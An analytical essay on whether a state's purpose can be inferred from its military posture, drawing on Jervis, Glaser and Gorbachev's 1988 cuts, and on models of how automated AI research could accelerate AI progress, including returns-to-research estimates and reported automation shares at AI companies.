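# Faster AI research as a capability behind all others, and whether its purpose can be told

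## The security dilemma and how weapons reveal purpose

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, build and test better AI systems, with less and less human labor. It speeds up AI progress, and because AI systems help with chemistry, engineering, software and much else, a state that does more of it can expect to build almost anything sooner, including medicines and weapons. This makes it a meta-capability, meaning a capability that speeds up the development of other capabilities. A state that sees a rival acquire it would want to know what the rival intends to use it for.

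Students of international politics have long asked whether weapons reveal their owner's purpose. Their central concept is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if none wants war. Part of their answer is that an observer learns little from the list of weapons a state owns and a good deal more from its posture, meaning how the state composes, places, supplies and trains its forces. A research program has no front line or ammunition dumps to observe. Before asking what an observer can learn without them, this section reviews how much observers of armies learned from them and how much of that critics dispute.

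### Fear without hostility

John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named the dilemma in a 1950 article, "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". He started from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority above the states can enforce agreements among them. Under anarchy, even a group that isn't greedy has to reckon with attack, so it gathers power. Its neighbors cannot be sure why, so they feel less safe and gather power too, which gives the first group more reason to fear them.

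Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, turned the observation into a theory of why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares states with householders. A householder can bar the windows or move to a safer street, which threatens only burglars. States have few ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or seaborne trade. When Germany built a battle fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain,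 but the Germans also knew that in any quarrel Britain could hold their colonies and trade hostage.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in a footnote, applies this reasoning to railways to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author argued that if Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain, but this was still better than letting Russia build alone. The author therefore favored building but, as Jervis points out, never considered the case in which neither side builds. The memorandum also describes a railway to the same place as defensive if it is British and offensive if it is Russian.

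Two simple games illustrate the security dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter would most like to cooperate, but cooperation can still fail because each may doubt the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would prefer to exploit the other's restraint, so greed adds to fear. Jervis holds that, in either game, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the harm a player suffers when it shows restraint and the other side does not. States that can survive a betrayal can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could let an aggressor show his intentions before acting. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by the time such intentions were clear.

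Leaders make the security dilemma worse when they do not see it. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and cited the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would prove Soviet guilt. Leaders can just as easily make the opposite mistake. British leaders of the 1930s, very conscious of how fear had fed the First World War, treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

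Both mistakes concern a state's type. Models in this field usually distinguish two types: the security seeker, which arms only to be safe, and the expansionist, which wants to gain at others' expense. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains why policy depends on telling them apart. The standard prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, which involves building up military advantages, communicating resolve, and weakening the adversary's economy. Against an insecure state, the same measures may feed the fear that drives its arming. Mistaking insecurity for greed can also be self-reinforcing. In the text published by Foreign Affairs, Glaser cites his own work and Andrew Kydd's on how competition caused by the security dilemma can lead states to attribute an adversary's actions to greed when it has other motives.

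### Two separate questions about weapons

Jervis's main contribution was to say what makes the dilemma stronger or weaker, and he named two variables that people still run together.

One factor is the offense-defense balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier or cheaper with the technology and geography of the day. Jervis divides it into two questions. The first, which shapes arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The second, which shapes crises, is whether striking first gives an advantage with the forces a state already has.

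Suppose a rival adds 100 units of arms and a state can restore its safety by adding 50. The rival, now slightly less safe, answers with 25, the state adds 12.5, and the total buildup converges on 200 units. In general, if each side answers an increase with a fraction *r* of it, the total is the first increase divided by (1 − *r*), provided *r* is below one. If defending takes more arms than attacking, say *r* = 1.2, each answer is larger than the last and the buildup never settles. Jervis argues, without using figures, that when defense has the advantage, each reaction is smaller than its stimulus and the two sides reach a stable equilibrium.

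The other variable is differentiation, or how well an observer can tell the forces a state needs for defense from those it needs for attack. It is separate from whether attack or defense has the advantage, since attack might be easy even when everyone can see who is preparing for it. Jervis considers differentiation the more powerful remedy. An advantage for the defense only softens the dilemma, while differentiation nearly abolishes it, because a state can then make itself safer with forces that threaten nobody.

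Crossing the two variables gives Jervis four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers buy the same arms as expansionists and have reason to strike first. Nearest case: Europe before 1914. | The dilemma operates, but states with modest demands can all be fairly safe. Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to this. |
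| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible. Security seekers can arm differently from expansionists and get warning. Hypothetical case: missile submarines that the other side can easily hunt. | Doubly stable. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive forces. Hypothetical case: missile submarines that nobody can find. |

Europe before 1914 shows how hard it is to tell a state's purpose in the doubly dangerous world. Bismarck's wars had been short, cheap and decisive, and statesmen expected the next one to be the same. They sought firm allies in advance, raised arms budgets in step with their neighbors, and believed that whoever mobilized first could wreck the other side's mobilization. Historians have argued for a century over whether Germany went to war to become a world power or to protect a position it was losing. Jervis finds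 the question partly misleading because leaders thought attack had the advantage, so war looked like the best way to achieve either goal. Expansionist and defensive states therefore choose the same action, which economists call pooling, and an observer cannot tell them apart by it.

The leaders misjudged the technology. Trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis holds that the first decade of the twentieth century would have belonged to the doubly stable world if its generals had understood their own weapons. A mistaken belief that offense has the advantage can therefore be destabilizing even when defense has it.

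Where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike, the kinds of weapons a state buys do not show its intentions. Jervis thinks how much it spends still offers some evidence, since a state that keeps fewer arms than its likely adversary shows that it cannot, or does not want to, overturn the existing order. High spending is harder to interpret, because a frightened state also spends heavily.

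A formal model from the Centre for the Governance of AI qualifies another of the table's assumptions, that offensive advantage is simply bad. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose arms levels and then decide whether to attack. Both do best when defense is strong, because keeping the peace then costs little. As the offensive advantage grows, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst in the middle of the range. This result concerns how well states fare under a given balance and doesn't change the value of differentiation.

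### What differentiation is good for

Jervis finds three benefits in it, provided that the defense is at least as strong as the offense.

Peaceful states can recognize one another if an army that can only hold ground looks different from one that can take it. A state that wants only security can then choose the first kind, and its neighbors can infer that it is peaceful. States do reason this way. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked why it wanted more arms. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States insisted that Japan keep to 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan asked for 70. A Japanese spokesman argued that the Japanese public would take the extra margin as a sign that the United States wanted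 to remain able to attack Japan.

Preparations for attack also give warning. A state has to develop and deploy offensive forces before it can use them, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. Its neighbors can keep their own forces small in quiet years and build up when they see those preparations. Much of the practical value of differentiation comes from this warning, because neighbors can rely on it without settling what the other state is really like, as long as that state cannot go from harmless to dangerous overnight.

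If the weapons that make attack possible form a recognizable class, states that want only to be safe can agree to give them up. Franklin Roosevelt proposed this to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933, arguing that eliminating the weapons of successful attack would make every frontier secure. The naval agreements of 1922 had come closest to achieving this. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without defended bases to reach Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's principle as strength "insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

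The United States and the Soviet Union banned most missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. When two states keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, a shield over one state's cities is offensive because it would let that state strike without suffering retaliation. Glaser uses the treaty to explain defensive realism, the school which holds that states can be very secure when defending is easier than attacking and when a defensive strategy does not also improve the capacity to attack. Jervis notes that such treaties have been rare. He writes that either states are not always willing to guarantee each other's safety or offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart.

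### Posture as evidence

The most clearly defensive weapons are those that cannot move, such as forts, which can keep an enemy out but cannot be used to invade his territory. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference classed armaments that could not move under their own power, or could move only after long delay, as useful solely for defending a state's own territory. Jervis adds three other barriers: early-warning systems, nuclear land mines across invasion routes, and the broad gauge of the Russian railways, which complicated supply for any army crossing the frontier in either direction.

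At the other end stands an army that can advance. Tanks alone do not make one. An armored force that means to go deep into another country has to cross rivers whose far banks the enemy holds, so it needs assault bridging and amphibious equipment. It has to keep moving after its first load of fuel and shells runs out, so someone must stockpile supplies close to the border. It needs artillery heavy enough to break fortifications, and it needs to rehearse all this together. A defender finds some of the same items useful for counterattack, but can usually do with fewer of them, lighter ones, and stocks farther to the rear. An observer who counts tanks learns how strong the army is. An observer who finds the tanks beside bridging units and forward fuel dumps learns what the army is ready to do. (Location does similar work elsewhere, as when a rocket stands in a missile silo or at a space-launch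 site.)

Soviet forces in Central Europe are the best-documented case. Moscow needed a large army there to hold its allies in place. But Jervis (2001) argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that it kept more troops than this required and organized them to take the offensive. Western leaders who saw the forces and the doctrine had to assume the worst. The United States responded with larger strategic forces and a wider range of nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union. Jervis concludes that the Soviet policy made the country less safe, and that it lasted because few civilian leaders knew much about it and Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the military.

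On December 7, 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without waiting for negotiations. According to *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. Assault landing units and assault river-crossing units would leave too, with their equipment. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, and the divisions that stayed would give up many of their tanks and take on an "unambiguously defensive" structure. Across the European part of the Soviet Union and its allies' territory, the cuts would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft, according to the Associated Press text published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.N. Address*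 (1988).

The river-crossing units were a small but informative item in this list. Cutting half a million soldiers makes an army smaller, but removing its assault crossing equipment takes away much of its ability to advance quickly across a region full of rivers while hardly changing its ability to hold a line.

Three weeks later the Politburo discussed how to carry out the promise, and the minutes at the National Security Archive (1988) show that its members understood others would judge Soviet intentions by how they did it. Gorbachev said that critics had dismissed his new thinking as mere words because not one tank or cannon had been withdrawn, and that the unilateral cut had changed how others saw Soviet policy. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, complained that the Defense Ministry's draft spoke of a "more defensive" bearing for the remaining forces, when the speech had promised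 an unequivocally defensive structure. He called the difference important and expected critics to point out every inconsistency. He also objected that the ministry offered only an "acceptable" level of openness, and only for the troops abroad.

Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defense minister, planned to withdraw three divisions in one year and three in the next. He would also remove the tank regiments from the tank divisions that remained in Germany, but keep their motorized regiments. He asked, however, whether the Soviet Union had to reveal the entire structure for the sake of openness. The reassurance depended largely on the internal makeup of the divisions, which the ministry did not want to publish.

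Western governments welcomed the cuts but also compared them with the forces that would remain. In a written answer in Hansard (1988), William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, called the cuts an important first step and noted that the Warsaw Pact would still lead NATO by about 2.5 to 1 in tanks and artillery, down from about 3 to 1. In Washington, the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* compared the cut of 500,000 men with a Soviet total of 5,096,000. It noted that a shrinking pool of recruits was making a force of that size hard to sustain anyway, and asked whether the men would come from combat-ready units or construction brigades.

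That was a fair question. Nobody at the Heritage Foundation could have known the answer in 1988, but it is in the Politburo minutes. Gorbachev said that the 500,000 were army troops and that another 100,000 construction troops would go too. Shevardnadze had wanted to announce 600,000, but Gorbachev refused because foreigners would say that the construction troops did not count.

### When a change of posture reassures, and what it costs

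An expansionist state can announce good intentions as easily as any other state. A change in its military posture is persuasive only if an expansionist would be less willing to make it. In "Realists as Optimists", an article from the mid-1990s, Glaser listed three policies that can pass this test: an arms control agreement that limits offensive forces, a unilateral shift toward defensive forces, and unilateral restraint, in which a state keeps less than it thinks it needs. A shift toward defense may make a security seeker little or no less safe, while restraint works as a signal because it leaves the state more exposed. Glaser argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that a state's room to use these policies depends on the balance between offense and defense and on how easily offensive and defensive forces can be told apart, both of which vary across time and place even though anarchy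 is constant.

In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, defense analyst Evan Montgomery (2006) notes that a state seeking security must often make itself more vulnerable to potential aggressors to prove its motives. He argues that this problem does not ease when offensive and defensive postures look different and defense has the advantage, as most writers had assumed. If defense is much more effective for the money, an expansionist state will also invest in defensive forces, so its posture will look the same as a security seeker's. A security seeker that wants to stand out must then give up a large part of its defenses, which is dangerous.

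If attack has a strong advantage, a state that gives up offensive forces shows its good intentions but may not survive. If offensive and defensive postures cannot be distinguished at all, a state has no harmless forces to shift toward and can reassure others only by being weaker. A state can therefore reveal its motives without endangering itself only when the postures look different and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. Under those conditions, a security seeker loses little by choosing defense, while an expansionist that did the same would give up a real chance of conquest. Montgomery illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

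This conflicts with Jervis's claim that aggressors in his doubly stable world reveal their intentions by the posture they adopt. If Montgomery is right, a rational aggressor in that world would build defenses like everyone else and wait for the technology to change. States would then struggle to learn what their neighbors are like, even though this is the best world to live in. Jervis can answer that such ignorance does little harm, which is true as long as conquest stays impossible.

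Gorbachev's 1988 cuts were informative because an expansionist planning a quick advance through Germany would have wanted to keep the units he gave up. The Soviet Union could make the cuts safely because the Warsaw Pact had enough of a lead in tanks and artillery to lose thousands of weapons and stay ahead, and because both alliances had nuclear weapons. But the cuts were a weaker signal if the Soviet Union was running short of recruits and money, because an expansionist might then have made the same cuts and called them generosity. Gorbachev told the Politburo that American conservatives were describing his initiatives as forced steps, and he conceded a grain of realism in that view.

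Military posture alone did not end the Cold War. Jervis ties its end to deeper changes in the Soviet Union, including Gorbachev's abandonment of the idea that international politics is a class struggle. Western observers saw that change and the withdrawals together, so it is hard to say how much the withdrawals alone would have persuaded them.

### The sceptics

The case against inferring purpose from weapons begins with the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, whose delegates tried to agree on which weapons were offensive. A list would have made a treaty possible, but they failed to agree on one. Salvador de Madariaga, the Spanish delegate, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister concluded more generally that every arm serves both purposes, so the only way to learn what a country's arms are for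 is to inquire into its intentions. If he was right, we can't use a country's arms to learn its intentions, because we would have to know the intentions first.

German delegates argued that even French fortifications were offensive, since forts along a frontier can shelter an army that is about to cross it. The French held that an army of citizens on short service suits defense, and the Germans disagreed with that too. Each delegation had an interest in a definition that excluded its own forces, so honest confusion alone is unlikely to explain these disputes.

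Later events supplied harder examples. German tanks broke through the Ardennes in 1940, and a concentrated reserve of French tanks would have been the best way to cut them off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield, although such missiles seem defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range. Fortifications can also help a country attack, by freeing its army to fight on another front. Hitler built a line of forts as well as an army of tanks. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister explained in 1936 that once the western fortifications were complete and France could no longer enter Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to see their foreign policies differently.

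Academic critics have challenged the theory itself. In a 1984 article, Jack Levy found that writers on the offensive and defensive balance of military technology defined it variously as the ease of taking territory, the character of particular weapons, the ratio of forces an attacker needs, or the reward for striking first. He judged the concept too vague and too broad to support a theory. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber examined cases such as railroads, artillery and small arms, and tanks, and found little evidence that leaders' decisions to go to war followed the technological balance. Blitzkrieg fits this pattern even in Jervis's account, since Germany set out to overturn the existing order and then looked for a way around the defense.

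John Mearsheimer's objection is more fundamental, because it would hold even if every weapon clearly showed its purpose. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that great powers always have some capacity to hurt one another, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that benign intentions may change, so the prudent response is to gather power. This theory is called offensive realism. Its newest statement, *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026), argues that great powers always face the dilemma, that it almost invariably drives them to compete for the means to security, and that the structure of the international system explains this better than offense-defense theory does.

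### How much of the reply survives

John Simon, then the British foreign secretary, replied that the lack of a fine line was no reason to deny that some territory lay well to one side of it or the other. To apply his point, we can ask whether a weapon does more for attack or defense in a particular situation, instead of giving it an absolute label. Even the interwar conferences produced some agreement on that question. Jervis reports that most delegations could at least agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are most useful to an aggressor. An aggressor needs them to break fortifications, while a defender can usually manage with lighter guns.

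The comparison works even better for whole postures. Many of the sceptics' best examples concern a single weapon out of its setting. A tank army with assault bridges, forward fuel and a doctrine of rapid advance is much less ambiguous than a tank alone. The Egyptian missiles that covered an attack in 1973 are also less ambiguous when considered together with the ground forces they protected, which were ready to cross the Suez Canal. Levy's complaint also loses some of its force, since an observer does not have to settle what "the balance" means for an entire age before asking whether a particular army could seize a particular stretch of land.

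But the reply has limits, most of which Jervis set out himself. A state seeking security will want offensive forces if attack has a great advantage, if it expects to have to retake lost ground, or if it has promised to help an ally by attacking the ally's enemy. After 1918, for example, France could protect its allies in Eastern Europe only with an army able to invade Germany. Jervis also thinks offensive and defensive postures could not be distinguished in Europe for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War, and he finds naval and tactical air forces hard to classify in any period. He considers it very difficult to infer intentions from land-based nuclear missiles, which can retaliate against cities or destroy other missiles in their silos.

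Western observers correctly saw that the Soviet army in Central Europe before 1988 was organized to attack, but the aggressive purpose they inferred from this is doubtful. Jervis reported in 2001 that the archives then open had not revealed any serious plan for unprovoked aggression against Western Europe. He concludes more generally that behavior alone rarely shows whether a state acts from hope of gain or fear of loss.

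An offensive posture is weak evidence that a state is expansionist, because frightened states, states with distant allies and states with stubborn generals adopt it too. A defensive posture is better evidence that a state is not expansionist, at least where an expansionist would have gained something from a different posture. It is also useful whatever the state's motives, because a state that has sent its bridging units home cannot cross the river this month. Mearsheimer is right that its leaders may want something else next year, but they would then have to rebuild the units, bring them forward and stock the supply dumps, and their neighbors would probably see them do it.

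That part of the reply is still valid, and it depends on physical facts. Taking land requires equipment that holding it does not, and that equipment takes time to assemble and has to be kept somewhere. If these facts were not true, the French foreign minister's answer would apply again.

Jervis met this problem himself in a passage on submarines. Missiles on submarines suit retaliation but can do little against the other side's missile submarines, which a state has to find with separate antisubmarine forces. A peaceful state could therefore show restraint, he wrote, by giving up antisubmarine research and procurement. But he saw that the same state needs to do the research to learn whether a rival could find its own submarines. An observer who sees a fleet of submarine hunters can still ask where they patrol and which submarines they train to follow, but cannot tell from research alone whether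 a state wants to sink the other side's deterrent or protect its own. Antisubmarine research at least concerns submarines, whereas automated AI research need not concern any military task.

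## How faster AI research speeds up every later capability

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use his term for AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of it happen in months or less.

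Good's word "unquestionably" is the weak point in his argument. Each machine may be a better designer than the last and still achieve less if the design problems get harder faster than the machines improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow from Good's premises if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Much recent work uses measurements to try to determine whether one would.

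The economist Zvi Griliches reached a related idea in 1957 by studying hybrid corn. Plant breeders had found a way of crossing inbred lines that let them breed a superior variety for each district. Griliches called this the invention of a method of inventing. Seed companies used it first to breed for the Corn Belt, where they expected the largest sales, and farmers in the South waited years longer for hybrids that suited their land.

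Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in 2018. They compared deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, with the optical lens. Lenses were used to make spectacles, but they also changed what scientists could discover when used in microscopes and telescopes.

Automated AI research lets AI improve itself, as Good imagined, and helps other sciences, as the microscope did. These effects have different limits, so a state could get much of one and little of the other.

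### When the loop feeds itself

In the extreme case, AI systems do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. The automated workforce could be large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that AI models read and write). In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives a workforce of about 20 million, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would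 need about as much computing power to run as today's.

Researchers use up the easy improvements first, which holds such a workforce back. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so they can't make that improvement again.

Whether progress fades or accelerates depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles efficiency, so the automated workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the harder problems, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the workforce grows just fast enough to keep up, and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows more than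 fast enough, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take in each case, assuming the first takes a year and the automated researchers do not duplicate one another's work.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
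| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Chan and his 21 co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

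Chan and colleagues suppose that software quality, *A*, improves at a rate of *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and *r* is λ/β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

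This scenario starts from full automation, which nobody has achieved, and leaves out shortages of chips and data. It treats an improvement in the quality of automated researchers as equivalent to a proportional increase in their number, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Its λ of 1.40 is also high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli caps λ at 1 because people who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's efforts. With λ at 1 and *r* unchanged, the same arithmetic gives about 23 months.

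The outcome is much more sensitive to how far *r* exceeds 1. Tadepalli's own baseline is 1.07, based mainly on how fast the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen. With that value, and λ at 1, a tenfold acceleration would require about 51 doublings of software quality, a factor of roughly two quadrillion. Progress would very probably reach physical limits first. In theory, growth is explosive both when *r* is slightly above 1 and when it is 1.9, but a rival government would hardly notice it in the first case and might have little time to react in the second.

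Nobody knows *r* nearly this precisely. The 90 percent ranges around Ho and Whitfill's estimates extend below 1 in two of the three subfields, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The data come from years when developers were also adding chips rapidly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

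### Frictions inside AI research

Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, which *r* is meant to measure; shortages of computing power and data; tasks that are hard to automate; and processes that simply take time.

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas on chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. The constraint is much looser if small experiments remain a good guide to what will work at a large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, but how far this will work is unknown. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his results hold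 only if the need for them turns out to be manageable.

Data are a similar difficulty, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have worked around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem, check whether the attempt succeeded, and learn from the result. The same approach suits AI research because an automated researcher can change code and quickly see whether it runs better. It suits biology less well, since the check may be an experiment on living cells that takes weeks.

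Tasks that resist automation slow everything around them. Computer scientists know the effect as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If AI can do a share *a* of some body of work and does it *m* times faster than people, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*m*).

The term 1 − *a* is the share of the work left to people, and however large *m* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *a*). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at the AI company Anthropic as its model Claude generated more of the code.

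An automated workforce can escape this limit only if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. Tadepalli therefore replaces the single *r* with two conditions, both of which an explosion must meet. AI systems must get more efficient at the tasks they already do, fast enough to offset diminishing returns, because otherwise taking on new tasks only divides the same chips among more work. They must also take over new tasks fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck.

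Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. He compares the growth in time horizons with how long research tasks typically take people, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. On his baseline figures, this is comfortably fast enough, with returns of 3.45 when only 1 is needed. Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, with returns of 1.07.

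Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the range of published evidence, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion. He rightly says that this figure is not a probability. The draws reflect how much published estimates disagree. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress, which accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in his result, differ by a factor of ten.

Of the frictions, time is supported by the least evidence. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and having faster researchers does not in itself shorten the run. They could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or find ways to train with less computing, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

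### Doubts about a runaway

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, built his analysis around this last friction. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he objects that the standard equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain fed back at once. In practice, AI developers have to repeat a loop of designing a change, building it, testing it and putting the improved system to work. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time.

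In an old thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and after four years they have completed infinitely many. This requires the time per doubling to keep shrinking toward zero. If every round of improvement takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit into four years, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

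Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times close to zero. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. He expects growth to accelerate for a period as machines take over from people. Once generation times are as short as they can get, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential and eventually level off.

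He also doubts how much measured returns can show. Whether a process runs away depends on how returns behave over its whole course, so returns above 1 over a few years cannot prove that an explosion is under way, nor can returns below 1 rule it out. He still accepts them as limited evidence, and suggests that laboratories also report their generation times. The estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues use seem best treated the same way, because they describe recent AI research under rapidly growing computing power, while the scenario applies them to a fully automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips.

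The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the explosion on other grounds. He argues that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, yet the performance of programs has risen only roughly linearly on measures such as chess ratings. If exponential growth in inputs produces only linear growth in ability, a self-improving system's progress should slow down. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players gives the odds that one will beat the other, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in strength. Neither scale is obviously the correct one, which is as much a problem for Thorstad as for anyone who takes a steep curve on some other scale as proof of an explosion.

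Acceleration could be dangerous even if the curve of AI progress never became vertical. Ord points out that if automation made AI progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, developers would make as much progress each year as human researchers alone would make in a decade. A state whose rival advanced that fast would have reason to worry.

### How large the acceleration is now

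Published figures on research acceleration measure the share of work that AI does, the productivity of the people who use it, or the pace of AI progress. AI's share of the work has risen steeply. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI systems also got better at reproducing research results, going from about 20 percent success on one benchmark in 2024 to near mastery fifteen months later.

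Code is only part of AI research, so a later figure from Anthropic is more informative. The company sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, meaning it did the work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 percent in March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published the totals without the list of tasks, so outsiders cannot check them.

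OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026, when it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

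Productivity is harder to measure, partly because people are poor judges of their own. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic put the gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 4 times. Its engineers also merged about 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research.

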